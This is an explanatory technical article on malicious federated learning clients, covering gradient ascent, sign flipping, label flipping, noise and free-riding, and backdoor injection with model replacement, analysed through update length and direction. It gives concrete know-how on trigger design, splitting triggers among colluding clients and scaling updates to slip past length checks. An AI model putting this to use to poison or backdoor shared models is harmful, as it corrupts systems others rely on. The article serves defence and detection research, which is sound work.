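# Backdoor and gradient-ascent attacks by federated learning clients, and how their updates differ from honest training

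## Federated learning and the updates a server sees

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with the people or organisations who hold it. Each participant, or client, trains a copy of the shared model on its own data and sends the resulting changes to a central server, which combines them. The term comes from *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016), written at Google with phones in mind, because the messages and photos on them are useful for training but private. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) reports that Google has since used the method in its Gboard keyboard and Apple in its "Hey Siri" voice classifier. It also lists proposals from medicine, insurance and drug discovery, where the clients would be whole institutions.

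Because clients train privately, the server cannot observe how they train. A dishonest client may try to lower the shared model's overall accuracy (an untargeted attack) or to teach it a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs with a chosen feature, called the trigger. Every client, honest or not, returns an update, which is a long list of numbers. Identifying dishonest clients from their updates requires knowing how honest updates arise and how much they differ from one another.

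### One round of training

A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. One small network that McMahan's group used to recognise handwritten digits has 1,663,370 weights. The loss is a score for how wrong the model is on a set of examples. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Moving every weight a small distance against its gradient therefore lowers the loss. That distance is the gradient multiplied by the learning rate, written η, so a weight with a gradient of 2 falls by 0.2 when the learning rate is 0.1.

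A client repeats this step many times, each time on a batch *b*, a small random selection of its own examples:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \nabla \ell(w; b)$$

Here *w* stands for all the weights and ∇ℓ for the gradient of the loss. The gradient on a batch only estimates the gradient over all the client's data, but it takes less computation.

A round goes as follows. The server picks some clients and sends them the current weights with instructions for training. Each client trains, then reports back, and the server averages the reports and changes the shared model accordingly. In federated averaging, the standard algorithm, a client with 600 images that makes five passes over them in batches of 10 takes 300 steps before it reports once. The server sees none of those steps. It receives only the difference between where client *k* ended and where it began:

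$$\Delta_k = w_k - w$$

It then adds the weighted average of these differences to the old model:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n} \, \Delta_k$$

where *n_k* is the number of examples on client *k* and *n* the total over the clients in the round. Suppose one client has 100 examples and wants to raise a certain weight by 0.4, while another has 300 and wants to lower it by 0.2. The weight moves by 0.25 × 0.4 − 0.75 × 0.2, or −0.05. Most of what the two clients asked for has cancelled.

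*Clustered Federated Learning* (Sattler, Müller and Samek, 2019) uses this form of the update. *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification* (Hsu, Qi and Brown, 2019) is among the papers that reverse the subtraction, so its server subtracts the average update instead of adding it. Training is identical under both conventions, but an inspector who confuses them will read every honest client's update as pointing in the opposite direction.

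### Length and direction

Two measurements describe an update as a whole. Its length (the papers say "norm" or "L2 norm") is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so an update with the two entries 3 and 4 has length 5. Length tells the inspector how far the client moved the model. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two updates:

$$\cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_j) = \frac{\langle \Delta_i, \Delta_j \rangle}{\|\Delta_i\| \, \|\Delta_j\|}$$

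The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products. Dividing by the denominator removes the effect of both lengths. The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Multiplying an update by ten makes it ten times as long but doesn't change its cosine similarities, so length and cosine similarity should be used together.

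Two random directions in a space of 1.6 million dimensions are almost exactly at right angles, with a cosine similarity typically about 0.0008 above or below zero. A cosine similarity of 0.05 between two updates is therefore far more than chance would produce, although it would be negligible in two or three dimensions.

### Why honest updates differ

*From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of how data affects federated training, separates two reasons why clients' updates differ. The first is noise within a client. Its data are finite and its batches random, so the same client training twice from the same model would send two somewhat different updates. The second is that clients hold different data, so they minimize different losses.

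Taking several local steps between reports makes the second cause worse. Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019) named this effect client drift in *SCAFFOLD*. All clients start the round with the same weights, but each has its own optimal weights, and every further local step moves it closer to them. The averaged update then moves the model toward the average of the clients' optimal weights, which is generally not the best model for all clients together. They proved that drift remains even if every client takes part in every round and uses all its data at every step, so better sampling cannot remove it. Hsu's group also observed that longer local training increases the variance of the updates.

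Charles, Garrett and colleagues (2021), in *On Large-Cohort Training for Federated Learning*, found that honest clients' updates under federated averaging were nearly at right angles to one another. A low cosine similarity between a client's update and the average of all updates is therefore not a sign of dishonesty by itself. If 50 updates of equal length were at exact right angles to one another, each would have a cosine similarity of only 1/√50, about 0.14, to their average. Any direction that the clients share raises this figure.

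The length of honest updates also varies, sometimes sharply. Charles and colleagues trained a model on handwritten characters, with no attacker present, and counted the runs in which training accuracy at least halved within a single round. This happened in none of the five runs with 10 clients per round and in four of the five with 800. The length of the averaged update spiked each time. Their explanation is that the shared model can fit a client's data so badly that the client's gradient becomes enormous, and that a larger sample is more likely to include such a client. Capping the length of the updates prevented the failures.

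Updates usually shrink as training goes on. Near a minimum of the loss the gradient approaches zero, and the steps become small with it. Random batches keep a little movement going. There is a more serious exception, which Sattler and colleagues work out for two groups of clients with different data. Let the groups hold the fractions *a*₁ and *a*₂ of all examples, and let *R*₁ and *R*₂ be their losses. Where training settles, the combined gradient is zero:

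$$a_1 \nabla R_1 + a_2 \nabla R_2 = 0$$

Either both gradients are zero, because one model suits everybody, or they are opposite and cancel. Their example is a model that rates the attractiveness of faces when half the clients like glasses and half do not. No single model can satisfy both halves, so the two groups' gradients stay opposite, with a cosine similarity of −1, however long training lasts.

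The equation also determines the gradients' relative lengths. If one group holds a tenth of the data, its gradient must be nine times as long as the majority's to balance it. An honest minority can therefore send long updates that point against everyone else's late in training, when most updates should be short. One would expect very similar updates from an attacker, and Sattler's group treats adversaries as a special case of clients whose data does not fit a model shared with the others. The derivation is for single gradients, so it holds only approximately for updates that sum many steps.

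### Simulating heterogeneous data

Client data is heterogeneous, which papers call "non-IID" (not independent and identically distributed), when its distribution differs from client to client. McMahan and colleagues simulated an extreme case by sorting a set of digit images by label, cutting it into 200 pieces and giving two pieces to each of 100 clients, so that most clients had images of only two digits. With five local passes in batches of 10, their larger digit network needed 229 rounds to reach 99% accuracy on this split, compared with 20 when they shuffled the images instead of sorting them.

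Most later experiments instead draw each client's mix of classes at random from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of proportions that add up to one. A parameter α controls how uneven the mixes are. With a very large α, all clients have the same mix; as α approaches zero, each client holds a single class. Hsu's group applied this to 100 clients with 500 photographs each from CIFAR-10, a collection with ten classes. In their most skewed settings, plain federated averaging reached an accuracy of 30.1%, and adding momentum at the server, which carries part of past updates into each new one, raised it to 76.9%. All the clients were honest in both cases, so a poor model is weak evidence of an attack.

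Two tests of a detector at α = 0.5 may use very different data splits, depending on the formula that defines α. Hsu's group (2019) divide α among the classes, while *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) gives every class the full α and describes 0.5 as severe heterogeneity. With ten classes, the per-class values differ by a factor of ten. At α = 0.5, two random examples from the same client have a 25% chance of sharing a class under the 2026 formula and a 70% chance under the 2019 formula, compared with 10% for an even mix.

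A Dirichlet split also varies only how often each label occurs in each client's data. It does not reproduce other differences between clients, such as two people writing the digit 7 differently. Some datasets have natural divisions that include such differences, like handwriting grouped by writer or lines from Shakespeare grouped by character, and results on those datasets are a more reliable guide to real clients.

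### What a malicious client controls

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, distinguish attackers by their access to the client. In data poisoning, the attacker can change only the training data, and the client's software then trains on it as usual. The update still comes from gradient descent, which restricts the form it can take. They give the example of the function max(*x*, *y*), whose gradient with respect to either input is always 0 or 1, so no choice of data can make it 7.

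In model poisoning, the attacker has taken over the client's device or training program. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) lists the loss function, the learning rate, the number of passes, the batch size and the submitted update itself as things the attacker can then control. The update therefore need not come from training. The attacker also sees the shared model whenever the server selects the client.

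Researchers disagree about how many malicious clients to expect. Shejwalkar's group found that studies of untargeted attacks commonly assume 20% to 50% of clients are malicious. For a keyboard app with a billion installations, 25% would mean that one attacker controlled 250 million phones. Because breaking into phones and keeping control of them costs money, the group argues for assuming at most 0.1% when the attacker controls only the data and 0.01% when it controls the update. They based these limits on cost estimates and conversations with practitioners, not on a count of compromised devices, but their objection to the usual percentages is strong for phones.

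The argument that attackers control only a small share of clients is weaker for a group of hospitals. Avent and colleagues say such federations have 2 to 100 clients, and one dishonest hospital among ten is 10% of them. Shejwalkar's group still consider model poisoning unlikely there, because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software.

A hospital is identifiable and normally takes part in every round, so the server can build up a history of its updates. In a phone network, the server draws perhaps 50 to 5,000 devices per round from a population of millions or more. It typically has no identifier for them and will probably never see the same device twice. If 0.01% of phones are malicious and the server draws 1,000 per round, about 90% of rounds will include no attacker.

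### The inspector's position

Researchers judge an attack by two figures. Main-task accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the model handles correctly, and an untargeted attack aims to lower it. Attack success rate is the share of inputs carrying the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wants. A successful backdoor has a high attack success rate and leaves main-task accuracy nearly unchanged. Both figures are needed because a broken model that gives the attacker's preferred answer to every input has an attack success rate of 100%, but anyone who used it would notice the problem.

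A deployed server can measure main-task accuracy if it has test data, but it has no run with only honest clients for comparison. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that a provider whose model scores 80% may never learn that 85% was possible. The server also cannot compute the attack success rate, because that requires the trigger.

The server has the model it sent out. It also has each client's update, unless encryption hides everything but the sum of the updates. It usually has a count of each client's examples, which it cannot verify. It has neither the training data nor the number of malicious clients, which may be zero.

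It makes sense for the server to start with the length and direction of each whole update, which take little compute to measure. An average over a million weights can hide a change to only a few of them, so the server then examines individual layers, classes and weights. Next, it compares clients' updates with one another and, if it can identify clients across rounds, with their own earlier updates. These checks need adapting for language models, because clients often train only a small set of added matrices. Each measurement also needs a threshold, and any threshold may wrongly flag some honest clients with unusual data.

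## Gradient ascent, sign flipping, noise and sham training

A client that wants to damage the shared model can run the ordinary training program with one sign changed. Honest training subtracts the gradient of the loss from the weights. Gradient ascent adds it, so each step makes the model worse on the client's own data. Kerkouche, Ács and Castelluccia (2020), in *Federated Learning in Adversarial Settings*, define the step as:

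$$w \leftarrow w + \eta_{\text{adv}} \, \nabla f(D_M; w)$$

Here *D_M* is the malicious clients' combined data, *f* is the loss on that data, and η_adv is a learning rate that the attacker makes large enough to outweigh the honest clients. In this setting, the malicious clients collude by pooling their data, computing one update and each sending a copy of it. The identical updates are themselves a sign of the attack, since two clients that train separately on different data will practically never produce the same million numbers. According to the paper, the attack works better when there are many attackers or when their data resembles everyone else's.

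### One step and several steps

If an honest client and an ascending client start from the same model and use the same batch and learning rate, then after one step the honest update is −η∇ℓ and the ascent update is its negative, +η∇ℓ. A client can get the same result by sign flipping, which means training honestly and multiplying the finished update by −1. Kerkouche's group state this equality for a version of federated learning in which clients send only the sign of each entry in the update, so differences in learning rate do not matter.

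The equality fails after the first step, because each later step starts from where the previous one ended. For example, suppose a model with a single weight *w* assigns label 1 to the input 1 with probability *q* = 1/(1 + e^(−w)), and the true label is 1. The cross-entropy loss is −log *q*, and its gradient is −(1 − *q*). At *w* = 2, the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.881, so the gradient is −0.119. With a learning rate of 1, descent raises the weight by 0.119 and ascent lowers it by 0.119. The correct label is now more probable under the descending client's model, so that client's next step shrinks to 0.107, while the ascending client's next step grows to 0.132 because the label is less probable under its model.

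| Step | Size of descent step | Weight afterwards | Size of ascent step | Weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.119 | 2.119 | 0.119 | 1.881 |
| 2 | 0.107 | 2.226 | 0.132 | 1.748 |
| 3 | 0.097 | 2.324 | 0.148 | 1.600 |
| 5 | 0.082 | 2.495 | 0.193 | 1.240 |
| 10 | 0.059 | 2.830 | 0.492 | −0.458 |

After ten steps the descent update is 0.83 and the ascent update is −2.46, about three times as large. Descent slows down because the loss cannot fall below zero, while ascent can continue indefinitely because cross-entropy has no upper limit. The ascent steps in this example grow toward a limit of 1, but in a deep network a layer's gradient can keep growing because it also depends on the weights in the other layers.

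The same effect appears in a general approximation for *K* small steps. Let *g* be the gradient at the starting point and *H* the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move:

$$\Delta_{\text{descent}} \approx -K\eta g + \tfrac{K(K-1)}{2}\eta^2 Hg$$

$$\Delta_{\text{ascent}} \approx +K\eta g + \tfrac{K(K-1)}{2}\eta^2 Hg$$

The ascent update and the honest update add up to approximately *K*(*K* − 1)η²*Hg*, whereas a sign-flipped update and the honest one would add up to zero. The ascent sum is zero only for *K* = 1 or where the loss has no curvature along the gradient. For two steps in the example, the formula gives a difference in length of 0.0250, and the true lengths, 0.2515 and 0.2264, differ by 0.0251.

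With more than one weight, *Hg* usually points in a different direction from *g*, so an ascent update is only roughly opposite to the honest one. It is longer than the honest update when the loss curves upward along the gradient, as it typically does near a minimum but not everywhere on a neural network's loss surface. Adam, a common optimiser, divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so its steps stay about the same size whether the gradient is large or small. An ascending client that uses Adam should therefore send an update much closer to normal length than the example suggests.

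### Enlarging a reversed update

One reversed update does little in a large round. If 99 of 100 clients sent the same update and the other sent its negative, the average would still be 98% of the honest update. To cancel the other 99 completely, the attacker would have to multiply the honest update by −99, making it 99 times as long as theirs.

A client can also increase its influence without changing its update. The server weights each client by its reported number of examples, which the server cannot verify, so a client that claims ten times its real number gets roughly ten times the weight. Kerkouche and colleagues leave the count out of their aggregation scheme for this reason. Inspecting only the updates will not reveal a false count, so the reported counts need checking too.

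In *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics*, Mitra, Nipu and colleagues (2026) tested enlarged sign flipping in a federation of four clients. Each client had records of 50 simulated jet engines, and together they trained a network of 30,018 weights to predict how many operating cycles an engine had left before failure. One client trained honestly and then multiplied its update by −10 or −2. Under plain averaging, the root-mean-square prediction error was 16.6 cycles with only honest clients, 84.0 with the factor −10 and 73.6 with −2.

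Multiplying an update by −10 or −2 makes it exactly ten times or twice as long as the one the client would otherwise have sent. Mitra's group think the factor −2 keeps the length close enough to the honest range to pass a simple length test. They did not publish the honest lengths, but this is plausible because the updates of honest clients with unusual data can differ in length from the majority by more than a factor of two. A factor of −2 also reverses the update's direction, although the group write that scaling leaves direction unchanged, which is true only for positive factors.

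A factor of −2 is enough to outweigh three honest clients because honest updates point in different directions. Suppose the three honest updates and the one the attacker would have sent honestly all have equal length, and each pair has a cosine similarity of *c*. The part of the average that lies along the attacker's honest direction is then proportional to 3*c* − 2, which is negative when *c* is below 2/3. Charles and colleagues found honest updates to be nearly at right angles, which puts *c* far below that level. The shared model therefore tends to get worse on the attacker's data, and on any other client's data that resembles it.

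This also makes sign flipping without enlargement harder to detect. A flipped update has the same length as the honest update it reverses, and its direction is suspicious only if honest updates share a direction. If honest updates are at right angles to one another, reversing one leaves it at right angles to the rest.

### Label flipping

A label-flipping client gives its examples false labels and then trains on them by ordinary gradient descent. This is data poisoning, so it needs no change to the client's software.

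In the one-weight model, the false label is 0. The model gives this label a very low probability, so the first step is 0.881, more than seven times the first ascent step and in the same direction. The steps shrink as the model learns the false label, and the tenth is 0.138. After ten steps the update is −3.97, longer than the ascent update of −2.46. The ascent update becomes the longer of the two at the thirteenth step.

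With two classes, gradient ascent and label flipping push the weights in the same direction on each example, but the push is scaled by 1 − *q* for ascent and by *q* for label flipping, where *q* is the probability the model assigns to the correct label. Examples the model gets wrong therefore contribute most to the ascent update, and examples it gets right contribute most to the label-flipping update, so the summed updates usually point in somewhat different directions. With more than two classes they differ more, because ascent pushes the model away from the correct class while label flipping pulls it toward a particular wrong one.

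The evidence on how label flipping affects the length of an update is mixed. Shejwalkar and colleagues measured updates from clients with flipped labels on handwritten characters and found that the updates grew steadily longer as the number of flipped examples increased. Mitra and colleagues say that label flipping leaves the length looking normal, but they infer this from the design of their attack and did not measure it. Their network predicts the number of cycles left and whether failure is near, and the client flips only the label for the second, which counts half in the loss. The clients also train with Adam. These features make a normal length believable in that experiment, but they don't show that it would be normal for label flipping in general.

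The damage was smaller than from sign flipping. One label-flipping client among the four raised the error from 16.6 to 28.7 cycles.

### Noise and updates without training

A client can also skip training and send random numbers. If each of *d* entries has a standard deviation of σ, the update's length is about σ√*d*. Kerkouche's group used σ = 200, which gives a length of about 258,000 in a digit network of 1.66 million weights. The median honest update on the same digits had a length of 1.73, measured in a preparatory round for another of their experiments. Plain averaging failed to converge when 10% of clients sent such noise, but even a very simple check on update length would have caught them.

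Noise of normal length is much harder to notice, because it is nearly at right angles to every other update, as honest updates often are. It also does much less harm. With 100 clients in a round, one such update shifts the average by a hundredth of an ordinary update's length, and the direction of the shift changes from round to round.

Kerkouche and colleagues proposed a defence under which gradient ascent does more damage than noise. Each client sends only the sign of every entry in its update, and the server moves each weight a fixed distance in the direction of the majority, so malicious clients gain nothing by enlarging their updates. If 60 honest clients agree on a weight and 40 malicious ones oppose them, the margin is 20 votes. If the 40 vote at random instead, their votes nearly cancel, and the margin is about 60, give or take 6. In the experiments, with 1,000 clients and 100 in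 each round, a 40% malicious share reduced accuracy on handwritten digits from 98% to 79% under gradient ascent and to 94% under noise. At 60%, training failed under both, although the paper's convergence bound for noise does not rule out learning at that level.

Plain averaging failed to converge in all their ascent experiments, even with one malicious client, but the attackers also enlarged their updates tenfold or twentyfold, so the results do not isolate the effect of ascent. The sign vote has since turned out to reduce accuracy when data is heterogeneous. Shejwalkar's group measured 35.1% accuracy for a similar rule on photographs divided among 1,000 clients, compared with 86.6% for plain averaging.

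Some clients skip training to save effort, without meaning to harm the model. In *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns*, Nakamura (2026) calls clients free-riders if they submit fake updates to receive the finished model. Nakamura focuses on federations of companies, which may be competitors and may stop training when budgets or priorities change. Contracts can require them to train but don't show whether they did.

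Nakamura describes several kinds of fake update:

- Random numbers between −*R* and *R*. The length is about *R*√(*d*/3), so the free-rider can choose *R* to match an honest update.
- The received model with a little noise added. The update then consists of nothing but the noise.
- A replay of the last change in the shared model, which the free-rider gets by subtracting the previous model from the current one.
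- The same replay with noise added.

A replay is as long as the previous round's average update. If ten honest clients send updates of equal length at right angles to one another, their average is 1/√10, or about 32%, as long as each of them. A replay therefore tends to be shorter than an honest update. It also points in the direction the model last moved, so it can agree with the other clients' updates better than an honest update does. Several free-riders who replay without noise send identical updates, as colluding gradient-ascent clients do, but adding noise makes the replays differ.

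Free-riding does little damage. If three clients in ten return the model unchanged, the average update shrinks by 30% and training slows down. Replayed updates act much like server momentum, which helped in tests by Hsu's group, so a model can perform well even if some clients didn't train.

### Traces that coincide

Some of these behaviours produce the same update. One step of gradient ascent at ten times the usual learning rate gives the same vector as an honest step multiplied by −10. Random numbers look the same whether a client sends them to damage the model or to avoid the computation of training. The server loses little by failing to distinguish the behaviours in each pair, because it would reject both.

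A more serious problem arises when a malicious update is identical to an honest one. A client that flips labels runs the same computation as an honest client whose data really has those labels. In the glasses example from Sattler and colleagues, a client that lied about its taste would send the same update as one that really had the opposite taste. No measurement of the update can distinguish the two clients, because they differ only in whether their labels are true.

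Other honest updates partly resemble attacks. When an honest minority's updates are long and point against the majority's, they look like sign-flipped updates that have been scaled up. An honest client whose data the model already fits well sends a short update, as a free-rider may. Honest clients also sometimes add noise to protect their data. Kerkouche and colleagues built a private version of the sign vote in which every honest client adds noise and encrypts the result, so the server sees only the sum. Because the server couldn't see individual updates, malicious clients could leave out the noise and multiply their signs by 5,000. Training failed when only 1% of the selected clients were malicious. Watching clients over several rounds can help tell some of these cases apart, since fresh noise has no pattern from round to round while an honest client's data changes slowly.

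### Gradient ascent at production scale

Shejwalkar's group tested gradient ascent with far fewer attackers than earlier studies had used. They divided handwritten characters among 34,000 clients, CIFAR-10 photographs among 1,000 and shopping records among 5,000. The server drew 50 clients per round for the characters and 25 for the other two. Training lasted 1,000 rounds for the photographs and 500 for the other two. Malicious clients used gradient ascent to raise the loss. When the server used plain averaging, they then multiplied the update by an arbitrarily large number.

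With 0.01% of clients compromised, accuracy under plain averaging fell from 86.6% to 82.9% on the photographs and from 85.4% to 76.4% on the shopping records. For the characters, the paper's introduction reports a fall from 83.4% to 73.4%, but its results section reports a loss of about 2 percentage points from 82.3%. The sizes of these losses are therefore uncertain, but the model remained usable by the paper's measure in every case.

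When 1% of clients were compromised and the server used a robust aggregation rule, gradient ascent lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in most settings, even when the attackers tailored their updates to the rule. Capping the length of each update worked about as well as more elaborate rules. Under plain averaging, the study describes the damage from similar shares of compromised clients as high.

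Shejwalkar's group presents the 0.01% results as a refutation of earlier claims that one compromised client can stop plain averaging from converging. The two findings conflict less than this suggests, because the group also says that the model learns nothing further once the server selects a single attacker of this kind. The model is protected because such selections are rare. At 0.01%, the server would select an attacker two or three times in a whole run on the characters or photographs, and about once on the shopping records. At 1%, about 39% of the 50-client rounds would include one. In a federation of 1,000 clients, 0.01% is a tenth of a client, so the figure for the photographs must refer to how often an attacker appears, not to a fixed number of attackers.

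They score each run by the highest accuracy that the model reaches in any round, so a model that trains well for 300 rounds and then collapses keeps its score from before the collapse. This is reasonable if the server saves old models and notices the failure in time, but it does not show that training survives the attack.

They argue that controlling a large share of clients would be too expensive, estimating about $25 for each phone an attacker could take over. For the keyboard app, with its billion installations, 0.01% of the phones would cost about $2.5 million and 25% would cost $6.25 billion, before paying anyone to run them. They add that someone with that much access could make more money from stolen passwords or ransomware. An insider who could alter the app on a large share of phones could probably control the server too.

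Later work has not settled the question, because much of it concerns smaller federations. Mitra and colleagues also report the best round of each run, but their attacker is one of four clients and takes part in every round. With the factor −10, the error was 84.03 cycles in all five repetitions, so no early round produced a good model. Their label-flipping result also counts against the finding by Shejwalkar's group that data poisoning had no effect on federations of institutions, even under plain averaging. However, Shejwalkar's group simulated 50 institutions and compromised a small percentage of the users who supplied the institutions' data, whereas Mitra's group corrupted a quarter of the federation.

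High attacker shares remain common in experiments. Mitra and colleagues cite a 2026 test by Tallat and colleagues in which 20% of clients performed gradient ascent on the same engine data. Raj and colleagues report that attack settings still vary so much between studies that methods are hard to compare. None of these studies counted attackers in a deployed system.

### Ascent for other purposes

A client may also use gradient ascent to learn about other clients' data, a method Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr described in 2019 in *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*. The attacker wants to know whether a certain record, such as one patient's file, is in another client's training data. It raises the model's loss on that record by gradient ascent, sends the update and checks the loss in the next shared model. The loss falls sharply if another client trains on the record, and less if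 none does. Repeating this over several rounds makes the difference clearer.

This attacker has no reason to damage the model in general. It runs gradient ascent on one or a few records and can train normally on the rest of its data, so most of its update may resemble an honest client's. A test that detects sabotage by flagging long updates that oppose the majority could easily miss it.

An honest client may also use gradient ascent, to remove the influence of its data from a model. People or institutions sometimes ask for such removal, and retraining without the data takes a lot of computation. In 2022, Halimi, Kadhe and colleagues proposed a procedure that requires less computation in *Federated Unlearning*. The departing client performs gradient ascent on its own data to undo what the model learned from it. Because cross-entropy has no upper limit, unrestricted ascent would eventually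 ruin the model for everyone. The client therefore keeps its weights within a fixed distance of the average of the other clients' models, which it computes by subtracting its own contribution from the shared model. The remaining clients then train for a few more rounds to repair any damage.

The departing client's update can have a large norm and point against the other clients' updates, even though the client is following the agreed procedure. A server that offers removal should log each request and exempt the resulting update from its ordinary tests, because the same update without a request would be good reason for suspicion.

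## Backdoor injection

An attacker planting a backdoor wants the shared model to stay accurate on ordinary inputs, so the attacker's client trains on both ordinary data with correct labels and triggered examples, which contain the trigger and carry the label the attacker wants. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) put 20 triggered photographs into every batch of 64 (31%). The client lowers its loss by gradient descent, as an honest client does.

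The ordinary examples teach the model to give the attacker's label only when the trigger is present. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues used a small pixel pattern as the trigger and "bird" as the label, they needed 20,000 ordinary images, because with fewer the model classified most inputs as birds. The ordinary examples also contribute roughly what an honest client with the same data would have sent, which is why the update as a whole resembles an honest one.

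### Kinds of trigger

The simplest trigger is a pattern that the attacker adds to the input. In *Federated Art Chase*, Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) turned 32 pixels white in the bottom-right corner of sketches and labelled the sketches "donut". In text, the pattern can be a meaningless string such as "cf". The attacker has to alter every input that should activate the backdoor, so such a trigger is useful only to someone who controls the input.

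A natural feature of the input can also be the trigger. Bagdasaryan's group taught a model to classify green cars as birds, so any unedited photograph of a green car sets off the backdoor. In *Beyond Corner Patches*, Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026) used sunglasses on a face and a small blue cap above a stop sign as triggers. An attacker could attach the cap to a real sign.

Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, chose inputs that are rare as a whole. They labelled photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. The honest clients' CIFAR-10 training photographs include no Southwest planes, but an honestly trained model would normally still recognise one as a plane. This kind of backdoor affects few people, but it can affect the same people every time, such as those with an uncommon style of handwriting. The paper also includes theorems on how hard these backdoors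 are to detect in a finished model.

Finally, several colluding clients can split a trigger pattern among themselves. Herath and colleagues describe earlier work in which each client trains on one piece and the shared model learns to respond to the whole pattern. If the pattern consisted of four bars, for example, each of four clients could add one bar to its images. No client would train on the full pattern, and the part of each update that comes from the trigger would differ between clients.

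### How the trigger changes the update

Let *r* be the poisoned share, *g*<sub>c</sub> the average gradient on the clean examples and *g*<sub>t</sub> the average gradient on the triggered ones. The client minimises the average loss over all its examples, so its gradient is a weighted average of the two:

$$g = (1-r)\, g_c + r\, g_t$$

The update from one step is −η*g*. How far its direction departs from an honest update depends on *r*, on the relative lengths of the two gradients and on the angle between them. If they are at right angles and *g*<sub>t</sub> is *k* times as long as *g*<sub>c</sub>, the cosine similarity between the mixed gradient and the clean one is:

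$$\cos(g, g_c) = \frac{1-r}{\sqrt{(1-r)^2 + r^2k^2}}$$

If the clean and backdoor gradients are equally long (*k* = 1), a poisoned share of 0.2 gives a cosine similarity of 0.8/√0.68, or 0.97, between the mixed and clean gradients, and a share of 0.5 gives 0.71. The mixed gradient is also shorter, at 82% and 71% of the clean gradient's length. A client with a fifth of its data poisoned would therefore send an update that is slightly shorter than an honest one and points in nearly the same direction.

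The assumption of equal lengths is often wrong. Before the model has learned the backdoor, the attacker's label produces a long gradient for the same reason as in label flipping. In that case, the one-weight model's first step was about seven times as long with a false label as with a true one. Triggered examples also share a feature and a target label, so their gradients should reinforce one another, while those of varied ordinary examples partly cancel.

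| Length of trigger gradient relative to clean (*k*) | Cosine at *r* = 0.2 | Length at *r* = 0.2 | Cosine at *r* = 0.5 | Length at *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 1.58 |
| 7 | 0.50 | 1.61 | 0.14 | 3.54 |

Lengths in the table are relative to the clean gradient. At *k* = 3 and *r* = 0.2, the mixed gradient is exactly as long as the clean one, so a length test would miss it even though its direction has visibly changed. Wang's group found that training on their poisoned photographs usually made updates longer than normal, which suggests a high *k*. Their poisoned share could also be high, because they report that the attack works well when rare inputs make up more than half of the client's data, though it works less well when the client trains only on rare inputs.

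The relative length also changes over time. Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, write the update as the same kind of mixture, with an added noise term. They measured how strongly the combined update pointed in the backdoor direction and found that this rose quickly, peaked and then declined over many rounds. Once the model gives the attacker's label to triggered inputs, their loss is near zero and little gradient remains. The client's update then looks almost the same as an honest one, although its data is still poisoned, so an inspection that starts late may find nothing. The researchers found the backdoor direction by subtracting the average update of the clean clients from that of the affected ones. A server can't do this because it doesn't know which clients have poisoned data.

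The right angle is also only an approximation. A triggered photograph of a car still looks like a car, but the attacker's label pushes the model away from the correct answer for cars, so the trigger gradient can partly oppose the clean one. If the two gradients have equal lengths and a cosine similarity of −0.3, the result at *r* = 0.5 falls from 0.71 to 0.59, while at *r* = 0.2 it hardly changes. The formula describes only a single step. Over hundreds of local steps, the client's model may learn much of the backdoor, so that ordinary data mostly determines the later steps.

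The biggest practical difficulty is that the server never receives *g*<sub>c</sub>, so it can compare the update only with a reference such as the average of all updates. If the trigger part is at right angles to the reference, the client's cosine similarity to the reference is its honest value multiplied by the figure in the table. An honest value of 0.14, as in the earlier example of 50 clients at right angles, would fall to 0.136 at *r* = 0.2 and *k* = 1. Ordinary differences between clients would hide a change of that size.

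### Dilution and model replacement

Averaging weakens a backdoor that only one client trains. Suppose a certain weight must rise by 1.5 for the backdoor to work. If one client's update raises it by 1.5, nine other clients' updates leave it unchanged, and the server averages all ten equally, the weight rises by only 0.15. The client can compensate by multiplying its update by ten, so that the weight rises by the full 1.5 after averaging.

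Bagdasaryan's group named this model replacement. If a client has the fraction *p* of the total weight and multiplies its update Δ by 1/*p*, the server computes:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w + p \cdot \frac{1}{p}\Delta + \text{(honest contributions)} = w + \Delta + \text{(honest contributions)}$$

The first two terms are the attacker's own trained model. The honest contributions tend to cancel out when training is nearly finished, so the shared model becomes approximately the attacker's model. Because the attacker also trained on ordinary data, this model still performs well on the main task.

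The enlargement factor depends on the server's rule and the number of clients in the round. In the group's photograph experiment, ten clients took part per round, but the server moved the shared model only a tenth of the way toward their average, so full replacement required a factor of 100. An attacker who doesn't know the correct factor can use a smaller one. This replaces the model only in part, but it still gave a high attack success rate in the word-prediction tests.

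Scaling up a backdoored update changes only its length, so its cosine similarity to the clean gradient stays the same. An update scaled by 100 may not be exactly 100 times as long as an honest one, because the attacker may train differently. In the photograph experiment, the attacker started with half the honest clients' learning rate but made six passes over its data instead of two.

The update's length also depends on what the backdoor trains the model to do. In a word-prediction model, an update that trained it to complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious" had a length of 53.3 after being multiplied by 80. The length was 89.5 for the rarer word "palatable" and 37.3 for the common word "amazing". The model has to change less when it already assigns a high probability to the attacker's word.

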